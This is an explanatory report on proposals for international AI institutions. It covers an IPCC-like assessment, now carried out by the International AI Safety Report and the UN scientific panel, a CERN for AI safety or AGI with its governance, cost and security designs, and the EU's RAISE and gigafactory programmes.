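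AI good enough to be worth sharing for these purposes may also be dangerous. A general-purpose model that helps engineers find and fix security holes in a hospital's computers can also help an attacker find them. The Collaborative might therefore have to exclude countries likely to use AI for non-peaceful purposes, which would undercut its claim to serve everybody. Even safe models may do little good where people lack reliable internet access or training. Ho and colleagues think the Collaborative may be a viable way to spread benefits, but question whether it would work better than other kinds of development aid. They also leave open whether it could hold powerful technology without spreading it.

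The AI Safety Project is the only one of the four modelled on CERN. It is also modelled on ITER, the international fusion reactor project. It would bring together leading researchers, engineers and a large amount of compute to study how to make AI reliable and hard to misuse. Unlike CERN, it need not belong to governments. In the paper, the US and British governments, AGI labs and civil society groups are expected to lead it at first, and broad membership is a goal only for the long run.

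To be useful, the project would need access to the labs' best models. Companies might refuse, because outsiders with access could copy the model weights or work out how to build a similar model. Ho and colleagues partly address this by noting that researchers can test a model for dangerous abilities by sending it questions over the internet, without holding the weights. Those who study a model's inner workings need the weights, but may be able to use an older, less sensitive model. This is the paper's most detailed treatment of access, and it would let a good deal of safety research go ahead without a company handing over its newest system.

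The project might also do harm by drawing safety researchers away from the labs, where they can see how developers build new models and object if something looks wrong. Joint appointments could reduce this loss. Ho and colleagues say it "remains to be seen" whether a shared project is the best way to do this research.

### Where the paper and the speeches differ

The CERN for AI safety that Hassabis described in October 2023 is close to the paper's AI Safety Project, but the paper has no equivalent of the CERN for AGI he described later. It covers "advanced AI", meaning highly capable, general-purpose systems, and has no plan for labs to hand over the last stage of their work. The only body it proposes that might develop frontier AI is the Collaborative, whose main purpose is to provide access to the technology.

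Ho and colleagues say that the Collaborative would probably also carry out safety research, and that with more resources it could become a world-leading safety project. Such a merged body would be the closest thing in the paper to Hassabis's later idea. It could still be one developer among several, whereas he wanted the world's best researchers to work on the final steps together. But according to the notes on his podcast appearance, he expected different countries and people to have their own AGIs once researchers had found a safe way to build them, which suggests some overlap.

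They also differ on the order in which to create the institutions. Hassabis wanted a panel first, then a laboratory, then perhaps an inspectorate. Ho and colleagues call expert consensus a possible "promising first step", but present the four institutions as complementary and set no timetable. Their doubts about the Commission also apply to Hassabis's plan, which could be stuck at its first stage for a long time if a panel cannot settle the science quickly.

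The paper covers more of the checklist than the interviews do, leaving out only the start date. But it mostly sets out options, so a government could not have founded any of the four bodies from it. It does not say whether the bodies should be new organisations or additions to existing ones. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, an August summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Ho (2023) listed the remaining questions: which models fitted the need, how to design them in practice, and whether anyone could solve their problems.

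The paper does not set out company policy either. Ho and colleagues say they are not arguing that their grouping of functions is the most promising, and they ask for more "analytical and practical attention" to the subject rather than for a particular body. Eight of them did not work for Google. The company was evidently willing to publicise the work, and its policy staff knew about it, but neither fact commits it to giving an AI Safety Project access to Gemini.

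### Later work on inspection

Ho wrote about the IAEA again in 2023, in an article with Google DeepMind colleague Harry Law on the agency's dual mandate of promotion and inspection. The article was part of what Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes as a limited debate on an IAEA for AI. Academics, companies and leaders including the Pope and the UN Secretary-General proposed such an agency in mid-2023, but Belfield complains that nobody backed the idea with a substantive proposal at the time.

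Belfield quotes Article II of the IAEA's statute, which sets out the agency's mandate. The agency must try to "accelerate and enlarge the contribution of atomic energy" to peace, health and prosperity, while ensuring as far as it can that its own assistance does not serve a military purpose. Belfield would give an AI agency two similar duties, to help spread frontier AI and its benefits, and to develop safeguards and monitor compliance with them.

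The 2023 institutions paper mostly keeps these duties apart, with the Collaborative sharing AI and the Governance Organization setting and perhaps enforcing the rules. A dual mandate would put both in one agency. Countries without frontier labs would then have a reason to accept inspections, because they would get AI technology in return. That incentive would be weaker for the countries that most need inspecting, since they already have the technology. An agency with both duties might also be lenient with unsafe projects for fear of slowing the spread of AI.

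Ho, Trager and Carnegie, who co-wrote the institutions paper, also helped write a more specific plan in 2023, which *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) cites. It proposed an International AI Organisation modelled on ICAO, the FATF and the UN's shipping agency. Belfield explains that this organisation would monitor and certify whole jurisdictions, while an IAEA for AI would monitor individual companies and data centres and might inspect them itself. Governments would probably find certification of jurisdictions easier to accept, because foreign inspectors would have less reason to enter a company's buildings. But the reliability of a certificate would depend on how well the national regulator supervised its companies.

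## Do governments now have an IPCC for AI?

Governments now have two scientific assessments of AI that resemble the IPCC's work. The British government commissioned the first, the International AI Safety Report, after the summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Full editions came out in January 2025 and February 2026. The second comes from a panel of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly created, which published its first findings in July 2026. Hassabis had wanted to start with "something like the IPCC", and governments have come closer to carrying out this part of his proposal than any other. But unlike with the IPCC's reports, governments do not approve the text of either assessment, and no treaty negotiation relies on them.

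### From Bletchley to the International AI Safety Report

The countries at Bletchley agreed to support an international report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI, according to the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023). As host, Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio to produce it. Bengio had co-written the 2023 institutions paper, which proposed a Commission on Frontier AI with much the same role.

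More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), and a team of just over 30 people wrote it. Specialists reviewed early chapters, and then a full draft went to senior academics, companies, civil society groups and a panel of experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. The nominated experts could give only technical feedback. The writers decided which comments to accept, and Bengio had final responsibility.

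Google DeepMind reviewed the draft, as did OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft. James Manyika of Google and Allan Dafoe of Google DeepMind also commented informally. Google DeepMind therefore had a chance to correct or dispute the draft's claims about frontier AI, but it could not block a finding.

For the second edition, Bengio and his team dropped subjects such as copyright, bias and environmental damage to concentrate on dangers from the most capable models, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control. They make no policy recommendations.

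Unlike China, the United States did not nominate an expert for the second edition. The American government had supported the first edition and commented on drafts of the second, but it declined to sign the final version. Although researchers at Stanford, Princeton and MIT helped write the text, the government with the most direct authority over the leading labs has not endorsed the current account of the risks.

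### From a UN advisory body to a UN panel

The second assessment began with an advisory body to the UN Secretary-General, which Manyika co-chaired. Minkara, writing for the UN's information centre in Washington, calls the scientific panel the "direct product" of a recommendation by that body. UN member states took up the idea in September 2024 in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on technology policy. The General Assembly settled the details in a resolution it adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025).

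Under the resolution, the Secretary-General recommends 40 candidates from an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them for three years. Governments can nominate people, but members serve in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The panel must publish one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year and can add briefs on particular subjects. It may not deal with military AI.

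The resolution gave the panel no budget of its own. The UN General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to support it from existing resources and encouraged governments, companies and foundations to contribute. The Assembly can reconsider the panel's terms when it reviews the Compact at its 82nd session, which opens in September 2027. It could therefore change or close the panel before the first members finish serving in February 2029.

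American opposition became public when the General Assembly appointed the panel's members on 12 February 2026. The United States asked for a recorded vote and called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The US said the UN should keep to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and should not try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. Since the panel cannot regulate anything, the objection makes more sense when applied to what the panel might lead to. Hassabis did present an IPCC for AI as something to "build up from".

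The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, Ukraine because it thought the Russian nominee's links to a state-owned bank might be a conflict of interest. Newsday reported that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China. Of the UN's 193 members, 72 did not record a vote, so the margin overstates how many governments actively supported the panel.

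The 40 members come from 37 countries. The United States has two members despite its vote, the same number as China and Germany. The United Nations describes the members as independent of "any government, company or institution", but the resolution does not bar company employees. It does require candidates to disclose conflicts of interest. The panel's first publication lists members by country, not employer, so readers have to look up who works for an AI company.

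### The panel's first findings

The panel first met in March 2026 and published the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) on 1 July. By then it had held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic organisation, had given money or other help. Bengio co-chairs this panel too, with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. Two other members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers to the Safety Report. Because of this overlap, agreement between the two assessments is weaker confirmation than agreement between two unrelated groups would be.

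The UN panel covers many more subjects than the Safety Report, including schools, farming, children's safety and the poor performance of AI in most of the world's languages. Its central finding is that AI is improving faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern it. It also found that AI development is highly concentrated. In 2025, American institutions produced 59 notable AI models, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13. Private companies built 91% of the total.

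The panel sometimes comes close to giving advice despite its mandate. For example, it calls a UN-based platform for talks between AI developers, governments and scientists "one promising option". The Secretary-General, António Guterres, was not bound by that mandate and told governments at the launch, "Do not wait" (United Nations, 2026).

The following week, the panel presented its findings in Geneva at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to IISD, a think tank that follows UN meetings. The same UN resolution had created the Dialogue, an annual meeting of up to two days for governments, companies and others. Two co-chairs, in 2026 the ambassadors of Estonia and El Salvador, write a summary of each Dialogue. The next is due in New York in May 2027, according to Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded. Its co-chairs must also try to get governments to agree on "common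 understandings" about priorities. That could eventually lead to rules, but the resolution gives the Dialogue no power to adopt any.

### How close are they to the IPCC?

| Question | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the authors? | Governments nominate candidates | Britain commissioned the chair, who leads an independent team | The Secretary-General recommends members and the General Assembly appoints them |
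| Do governments approve the text? | Yes, line by line for the main summary | No, but experts they nominate comment on drafts | No |
| How often does it report? | More than five years for the current round | About once a year, with shorter updates | Once a year, with optional briefs |
| Does a treaty process use it? | Yes, the UN climate talks | No, it goes to AI summits | No, it goes to the Global Dialogue |

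The UN panel resembles the IPCC most in its legal standing. Nearly every country had a chance to vote on its membership, and the UN will exist whoever governs Britain. The Safety Report depends more on the British government, because the government's AI Security Institute provides much of the secretariat and a British ministry publishes the report. But the report concentrates on the dangers of frontier AI, which is closer to what worried Hassabis in 2023.

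The biggest difference from the IPCC is who controls the text. The IPCC agrees its summaries with governments, which gives it an influence over them that neither AI assessment has. The UN panel's publication carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the official view of any government, and the Safety Report has a similar one, so a minister who dislikes a finding can dismiss it as the view of the professors who wrote it.

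Line-by-line government approval would probably have prevented the UN panel's first publication. The United States objected to the panel's existence, and a consensus rule like the IPCC's would have let it hold up the text. The panel published within four months of its first meeting partly because it did not need governments to approve what it wrote. Giving up that approval for speed seems reasonable for a subject that changes as quickly as AI, but it makes the panel more like an expert committee than like the IPCC.

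The lack of a treaty process for AI matters at least as much. Countries have made promises under the UN climate convention and the Paris agreement, so a new IPCC finding can show that they are breaking those promises or that the promises were too weak. Governments have made no comparable worldwide promises about AI. In *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’*, Ressa told Kawamori that the UN is the body that could act, but asked, "will its Member States move?"

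### Can any panel keep up?

An AI panel on the IPCC's current schedule would have started work before Google DeepMind released its first Gemini model and still been drafting when the third generation arrived. The IPCC began its current assessment round in July 2023, and that October the Guardian was still describing Gemini as something the company was working on. By the end of 2025, the company had released Gemini 3 Pro, and delegates to the IPCC had not yet agreed when to publish the round's main reports.

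Measurements of what AI can do show the same problem. The United Nations panel cites a study which found that the length of software task leading models can complete, measured by how long it would take a human, has been doubling every four to seven months. If that rate holds, the length will grow three to eight times in a year. The IPCC's round began in July 2023 and will not be finished by the end of 2028. Over those five and a half years, even the slower rate would multiply the length by nearly 700. This is not a forecast, because trends like this can break, but it shows how little a government could learn about the models then in use from an assessment on the IPCC's schedule.

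Publishing every year helps, but an annual report still falls behind, as Bengio, Clare and Prunkl acknowledge about their own in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. When the first Safety Report came out in January 2025, models that reason through a problem step by step before answering were new, and their effects were uncertain. By the autumn, millions of people were using them every day. In the same period, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test written by experts in more than 100 fields, rose from about 5% to about 25%. The following summer, the UN panel reported a top score of 45%.

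They responded by publishing short updates between editions. The first, in October 2025, dealt mainly with new capabilities, and the second, in November, covered how companies manage risks. AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* reports one of the second update's findings, that the number of companies with risk management frameworks had more than doubled that year but nobody knew how well they worked. The UN panel can publish briefs on single subjects for the same purpose.

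A government can use an assessment that is a few months old to learn which AI abilities are improving, which safeguards fail and where experts disagree. This is a fairly good reply to the complaint that an IPCC for AI would be too slow. But such an assessment is much less useful for deciding whether a particular new model is safe to release. The International AI Safety Report 2026, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, came out in February and covered only evidence published before December 2025. By April, Anthropic had published a technical report on a new model, Claude Mythos Preview. The UN panel cited that report in July.

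Governments' response may now be the slowest part of the process, and even weekly reports from a panel would not speed it up. Bengio and colleagues point out that the best AI systems improve noticeably from month to month, whereas major laws usually take years.

### Did the idea come from Hassabis?

Official accounts of the UN panel and the Safety Report do not credit Hassabis. The panel's founding resolution names no individual and traces the panel to the Global Digital Compact, while Minkara traces it to the advisory body. Bengio and his colleagues attribute the Safety Report to a mandate from the world leaders who met at Bletchley.

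Hassabis was also not the first to suggest this, even that month. A week before his interview, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind with him, had called for a panel like the IPCC. The Guardian reported that British officials already supported the idea but were thought to want the UN to host it. The Bletchley countries agreed to the Safety Report little more than a week after the interview came out, which is very little time for one newspaper article to have changed so many governments' plans.

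On 27 October 2023, Schmidt and Suleyman set out a more detailed plan in *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023). Dario Amodei of Anthropic was also a co-author. The proposal gave principles for a new organisation that would stick to safety and security, stay out of regulation, and regularly estimate when AI would reach particular technical milestones. The panel would also protect companies' intellectual property so that they would feel comfortable sharing detailed information. The proposal left long-term funding and international support for further discussion.

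The Safety Report is quite similar to this proposal in its narrow focus and its forecasts of what AI will be able to do by 2030. This similarity does not show who influenced whom, because calls for an IPCC for AI were already common by mid-2023, and Bengio had made one himself.

Hassabis may still have helped. He was due to attend the Bletchley summit, and the support of a frontier lab's chief executive probably made it easier for ministers to argue that a scientific assessment was not hostile to industry. If anyone at Google had a traceable influence on the UN panel, it was Manyika, who co-chaired the body that recommended it. But he shared that role, and UN member states still had to decide to create the panel.

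### Thin evidence and company data

Ho and colleagues doubted in 2023 whether there was enough research on advanced AI for a panel to assess. The UN panel's list of gaps suggests their doubt was reasonable. The panel could not say with confidence whether AI's help with individual tasks will make whole economies more productive, how AI will change the job market, or how much it raises the risk of terrorists starting a pandemic. The panel also counted more than 40 types of instrument for governing AI, from laws to voluntary codes, and found little evidence about which work.

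Bengio and his colleagues reply that governments face an "evidence dilemma". If they act early, they may adopt useless or harmful rules, but if they wait for proof, they may leave people exposed to serious harm. A careful account of what nobody knows is useful to governments making that choice.

On jobs, the UN panel cites a study that found a relative fall of roughly 15% in employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Danish data show almost no effect on jobs, hours or pay. The panel takes this contrast as evidence that the same technology has different effects under different institutions. That may be right, but differences in how the researchers measured exposure to AI could also explain some of the gap. A minister who had read only one of the two studies would be far too confident about how AI affects employment.

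The objection that the panels depend on the companies they are assessing is harder to answer. Climate scientists can measure the atmosphere themselves, but scientists who study frontier AI often have to rely on the developers, who largely design the safety tests for their own models. The UN panel found that even government experts mainly see "the testing data that developers choose to share". Independent scientists cannot easily repeat the work, because developing a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. According to Bengio and his colleagues, the labs also have internal systems that are more capable than anything they have released, so outsiders may not be studying the most capable models.

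To show this dependence, the Safety Report puts an asterisk beside every reference that a company published or that mostly company employees wrote. This lets readers judge the evidence for themselves, but it doesn't provide a better source. The references for GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all have an asterisk, because the basic documents on each model come from the company that sells it.

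Some outside evidence is becoming available because researchers can download models with public weights and test them without asking permission. China, the European Union and the United States have also begun to introduce measures such as safety disclosures, incident reports and whistleblower protection. These should help, although most are too new for anyone to know how much they will reveal.

The UN panel's founding resolution asks it to analyse "existing research" and gives it no right to examine a model or see a company's test results. The panel also lacks the arrangement for sharing confidential information that Suleyman and his co-authors had in mind. If a lab withholds a worrying result, the panel can complain about secrecy in general, but it will probably never learn that the result exists.

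## Could a CERN for AGI work, and has any government started one?

No government has started a CERN for AGI. The European Union has promised something modelled on CERN, but so far it has only launched a scheme that gives scientists access to AI tools and a tender for large data centres. Several researchers have worked out how a joint AGI project might run. The hardest part of their plans is getting the United States and its leading labs to join.

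### Three projects that share a name

A "CERN for AI" can mean a joint effort to build AGI, a joint laboratory for safety research, or a shared computing facility for people who cannot afford enough chips. Hassabis called for the safety laboratory in October 2023 and was describing the AGI project by 2026. His remarks quoted so far do not mention a computing facility, although that is the version closest to what Europe is funding.

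| | Joint AGI project | Joint safety laboratory | Shared computing facility |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it produces | AGI, or the last steps towards it | Tests and methods for making AI safe | Computing time |
| What frontier labs give up | Eventually, their own frontier training | Some access to their models | Nothing |
| Effect on the race between labs | Could end it among those who join | Little, unless labs wait for its results | None, or adds competitors |

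The safety laboratory resembles the AI Safety Project in the 2023 institutions paper. Chatham House suggests the laboratory could supply things companies have little commercial reason to make, such as tests of a model's robustness, tools for auditors and datasets that reveal harmful bias. But it would probably not control the most capable models, so its staff would depend on companies for information and would often learn of problems late. This might deter some good researchers from working there.

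In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) are more hopeful about joint safety research than about a joint monopoly on advanced AI. They think a monopoly would run into some of the same obstacles as the plans for international control of atomic energy. Joint safety research might still succeed, because no state gains if a rival loses control of a superintelligent system.

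This kind of cooperation has Cold War precedents. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) cites a 1988 experiment in which the United States and the Soviet Union, while still competing in weapons, tested seismic methods for checking that each was keeping to limits on nuclear tests.

However, a safety laboratory would not do everything Hassabis wants for the final steps. Its researchers might find a flaw in a new model, but the company that built it would still decide whether to wait for a fix.

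### What would a joint AGI project need?

Brundage, a co-author of the 2023 institutions paper, set out one of the fuller plans in a December 2024 post, *My recent lecture at Berkeley*. A growing group of companies and countries would first build highly secure chips and data centres. They would then work together on safety and agree on how to proceed, before pooling their resources to build AI well beyond human intelligence. Finally, they would share smaller versions of it with the world.

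He puts security first because pooling the labs' best ideas in a leaky building would mostly help thieves.

Brundage suggests that companies give up their separate efforts in small, matched steps. One company might commit 1% of its computing power, a rival might do the same, and the first might then go to 3%. Companies could also sign promises that take effect only once enough others have signed. This is a sensible answer to the prisoners' dilemma that Hassabis described at Stanford, because no lab has to take a large risk on trust. It probably works less well toward the end, because a company that still had half its chips outside the project could pull out just before AGI and try to finish alone.

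*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the Oxford-based research organisation Forethought, is more specific and includes a draft treaty. Its author calls it work in progress and expects many of the details to be wrong. The project's nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the supply of chips. Members would ban training frontier AI models outside the project. The project would then hire one or more companies, such as Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic, to build AGI.

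Half of the project's data centres would be in the United States and the rest in other founding countries. The leaders of every founding country would have a switch to shut the data centres down. The project would also encrypt the model weights and give each founder a part, so that nobody could use them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. Taken literally, this rule would let six other founders unlock the weights without American consent, which the United States seems very unlikely to accept.

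Forethought's proposal drops CERN's rule of one vote per country. The United States would have 52% of the votes and could settle most questions alone. Releasing a model's weights, deploying it or choosing the goals developers give it would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The United States would therefore need at least five of the other eight founders to release a model, and any four of them could block it. The others could not release one without the United States, because they would have only 48% of the votes together.

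This is a much better release rule than "scientific rigour" because everyone knows who can block a release. But it leaves the other founders with little say in daily work, where many of the choices that affect safety are made.

Forethought would divide the profits through shares:

| Shareholders | Share |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders together | 15% |
| Countries that stop training frontier models | 10% |
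| Later members, including companies | 23% |

Countries that stopped training frontier models would get cheap but restricted access to the project's AI, even if they did not join. Countries that kept training them would lose AI-related trade. Brundage also wants to spread the benefits widely, but he does not say which results would be free and which the companies could sell. This is a serious gap because companies would want to know what they could still sell before agreeing to share their research.

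### How much would it cost?

CERN's members owe roughly $1.5 billion for 2026. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Alphabet plans up to $205 billion of capital spending for the same year, Amazon about $220 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. At $205 billion a year, Alphabet would spend $1.5 billion in less than three days.

In 2024 the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, estimated that a European CERN for AI would cost €31.5 billion over three years. *CERN for AI*, by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, allocates about €13 billion to buying 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 "superchips" and another €11.5 billion to connecting, housing and cooling them. It budgets €4.5 billion for 3,000 staff at an average of €500,000 a year each, because the project would have to compete with technology companies for researchers. Energy and other running costs make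 up the rest.

| Spending | Amount per year | Compared with CERN |
|---|---|---|
| CERN's member contributions, 2026 | About $1.5 billion | 1 |
| CFG's CERN for AI, average over three years | About $12 billion | About 8 times |
| Alphabet's capital spending, 2026 | Up to $205 billion | More than 130 times |
| Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, 2026 | About $740 billion | Nearly 500 times |

The comparison overstates the gap somewhat, because the companies' data centres also run search engines, online shops and cloud services. But Juijn and colleagues noted in 2024 that Google had already ordered at least 400,000 of the same superchips, twice as many as they wanted for the whole of Europe. They wanted the European project to back several neglected lines of research into trustworthy AI, any of which might fail, and did not expect it to win by copying the American labs.

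Governments could find the money if they thought it urgent enough. Juijn and colleagues point out that EU leaders agreed to borrow more than €700 billion during the COVID-19 pandemic. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if trends continue, and admits that politicians might find it difficult to raise that much.

A project that pooled the companies' existing chips would need far less new money than one that started from scratch. Hassabis seems to have something like this in mind, since his project would bring in the best researchers for the last steps. But such a project would have few resources until companies agreed to join, whereas CERN's members could build their accelerators without asking a company to give up its main business.

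### Would it slow the race?

The best argument for a joint AGI project is that a big lead would let it stop and check its work. Brundage argues that if the leading labs merged, the project could take its time, because a careless outsider would be too far behind to catch up by cutting corners. Forethought thinks that being able to pause for even a few months at a critical point could be hugely valuable.

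The project would also let rivals examine each other's work. Companies already pay outsiders to attack their models to find weaknesses, but they do not generally give competitors special access. Brundage points out that some of the best people for the job work at other AI companies. Testing by rivals is close to what Hassabis described at Stanford, but it does not require a merger. Labs could agree to test each other's models next year and still compete.

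Supporters of a joint project disagree about whether it should delay AGI. Hassabis thought his version might have taken ten years longer. Forethought wants to fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, and would accept earlier AGI in return for more control over when to stop. Brundage expects progress to speed up once members pool their resources. A government that joined to delay AGI could therefore end up funding faster progress.

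The other difficulty is China's participation. Belfield thinks a joint project between the United States and China is "neither feasible nor desirable", because AI has too many military uses and the risk of theft is very high. CERN, the International Space Station and the ITER fusion project brought rivals together, but their science had few military uses. He instead proposes a partnership between the US government, its allies and Western companies, and compares it to the programme that built the F-35 fighter jet.

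Forethought would leave both China and Taiwan off the list of founders. It would encourage China to join later, and it omits Taiwan partly to make that easier. Brundage hopes every country will eventually take part and thinks the project cannot put off the question of China for long.

A project without China might end the race between Google, OpenAI and Anthropic but make the race between countries worse. Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not yet seem to be racing towards superintelligence, but might feel forced to if the idea of a race takes hold. An alliance of America's friends that had the world's largest data centres and promised to cut others off from trade in AI would be fairly good evidence that such a race was under way.

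### Concentrated power and a single target for thieves

If one project builds the most powerful technology in the world, whoever controls it may become too powerful for anyone to stop. Brundage accepts that a badly designed CERN for AI could make this danger much worse. He replies that a technology can be concentrated in one place without giving one person or government power over it. Many countries share control of CERN's machines, for example, and governments set rules for electricity monopolies. He suggests requiring wider approval for the most important decisions and leaving some of them to people chosen at random, who would have no company or country to favour.

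Forethought argues that a group of democracies is less likely to become a dictatorship than a single country, because each member will insist on protection from the others. That seems right if the alternative is a project run by the US government alone, but less convincing if the alternative is several companies under ordinary regulation, where no single body has all the best models. Forethought lists the concentration and abuse of power as a disadvantage of a joint project compared with regulated companies. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) adds that a successful global project could become powerful relative to any one of its signatories.

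Belfield ranked three kinds of project from 1 (best) to 3 (worst). The rankings are his own judgements, but they make the trade-off clear.

| Quality | Private companies | One government | US and allies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Avoids a race | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Hard for its owner to misuse | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Secure against theft | 3 | 1 | 2 |
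| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The allied project comes first on five of the seven qualities, but last on whether it is likely to happen.

The ranking for security depends on who runs the project. Governments can protect secrets better than companies, but every extra country adds people who might leak them. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, defines five security levels for AI companies. At level 3 a company could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, and at level 5 it might stop most top-priority attacks by the most capable states. In 2024, Belfield wrote that no company had reached level 3.

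A joint AGI project would need level 5 security because it would be the most valuable target in the world, and Brundage makes reaching that level his first goal. Juijn and colleagues would start their European project at level 3 or 4 for sensitive work and go higher if its models became more valuable. Brundage suggests that no single researcher should know all of the project's methods, so that one leak does less damage. But he admits that too much secrecy could make it impossible for outsiders to trust the project, and would also make it harder for them to check the science.

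Good security would only delay the spread of superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to eventually let people build it on widely available chips. Brundage replies that a project with far more computing power should stay ahead of any outsider and could use its AI to improve defences. This helps if the danger is falling behind, but less if some abilities, such as designing a new biological weapon, are dangerous no matter who is ahead. He concedes that this point needs more work.

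### Why would the leader join?

CERN's members needed each other's money, and no company was competing with them to find the Higgs boson. Frontier AI labs can pay for their own computers, and they expect to make a lot of money from the results. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) makes a similar objection to the CERN comparison, because people are likely to use AGI mainly for business. It suggests copying Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. Intelsat sold a commercial service, so it is a better model than CERN for dividing ownership and profits, though not for open research.

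Forethought gives several reasons for the United States to join. Its allies could share the cost and send researchers. They could also promise it the first supply of advanced chips, or threaten to withhold equipment. For example, the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of a machine needed to make the most advanced chips. The author concedes that many of these threats are very unlikely today, but thinks they could become credible if governments knew that AGI was close.

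Governments would be most willing to join a CERN for AGI just before AGI arrived, when they would have the least time to agree on a treaty, move the chips and secure the buildings. Forethought proposes working out the design now, so that it is ready if political opinion suddenly changes. That would save months of drafting, but it wouldn't make secure data centres any faster to build.

The reasons for companies to join are weaker. Brundage mentions prestige, government contracts and a sense of duty. He also thinks companies might prefer a joint project to strict regulation or nationalisation. This is probably the most persuasive reason, because a company that refused to join could face one of those instead. Sharing costs is unlikely to tempt a company that can plan $205 billion of capital spending in a year. Competition law has no exception for safety, so even willing companies would probably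 need special permission to cooperate.

The Baruch Plan, a 1946 US proposal for international control of atomic energy, failed. Brundage thinks AI may be different because it began in private companies rather than armies, and because so few firms can make the best chips. The first point might make governments less hostile, but it also means that shareholders have to agree. The second is stronger, since a handful of countries could severely hinder a developer that stayed outside. But the United States is the most powerful of those countries, and it would have to agree to the plan first.

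### What has the European Union started?

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, promised in 2024 to propose a European AI Research Council. Juijn and colleagues quote her saying that Europe could use it to "pool all of our resources, similar to the approach taken with CERN". She said she wanted Europe to lead the world in AI innovation. Her pledge was meant to help Europe catch up with the United States and China, not to create the kind of worldwide project Hassabis describes.

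CFG turned the pledge into a detailed design in 2025. The project would build general-purpose AI and study how to make it reliable. Its members would be countries in the EU and the wider European Economic Area, with trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. The members would have final control, and two boards of experts would check the project's direction and its decisions about scaling up and releasing models. CFG recommended setting it up as an EU "Joint Undertaking", a legal form for partnerships that can include companies. This is the closest of the European plans to a CERN for AGI, but it is still a proposal from a think tank.

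The Commission's own programme for AI in science is called RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe. On 15 October 2026, at a summit in Dublin, it launched an online hub that helps researchers find data, computing power and expertise, according to EGI's *RAISE Hub* (2026). The Commission also asked companies and foundations to pledge models, chips, software or training. Google DeepMind, Nvidia and the French AI company Mistral were among the first to do so, according to The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026).

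*Intelligence artificielle* (2026), from the regional French news site Breizh-Info, gives a starting budget of €107 million and more than €3 billion a year by 2028, though the larger figure probably includes other EU research spending. The starting budget is about a twelfth of what CERN's members pay in a year, and it funds the use of AI in science rather than the building of AGI. Under its pledge, Google DeepMind is helping European scientists but does not have to share control of Gemini or stop any of its own work.

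The EU's other programme is much bigger. On 30 July 2026, the EU invited bids for up to seven AI "gigafactories", very large data centres for training and running advanced models. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* (Stan, 2026) puts the total at about €30 billion, with €10 billion from the EU and its member states and the rest from private investors. The EU has firmly committed only around €1 billion, which member states should match, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026). Any more EU money depends on the next long-term budget.

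The tender is for four sites with at least 75,000 advanced AI chips each and three with at least 100,000. If companies build all seven, Europe will have at least 600,000 chips. The 200,000 superchips in the CFG plan contain 400,000 AI chips, so by chip count the gigafactories would have more hardware than CFG thought a CERN for AI needed.

But the gigafactories will serve many users rather than a single research project. Groups of companies will build and run them, while public bodies buy computing time, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing partnership, already has the legal form that CFG recommended. Start-ups, universities, industry and public authorities will use the machines for their own purposes, so a gigafactory could easily support ten competing models instead of a single shared model.

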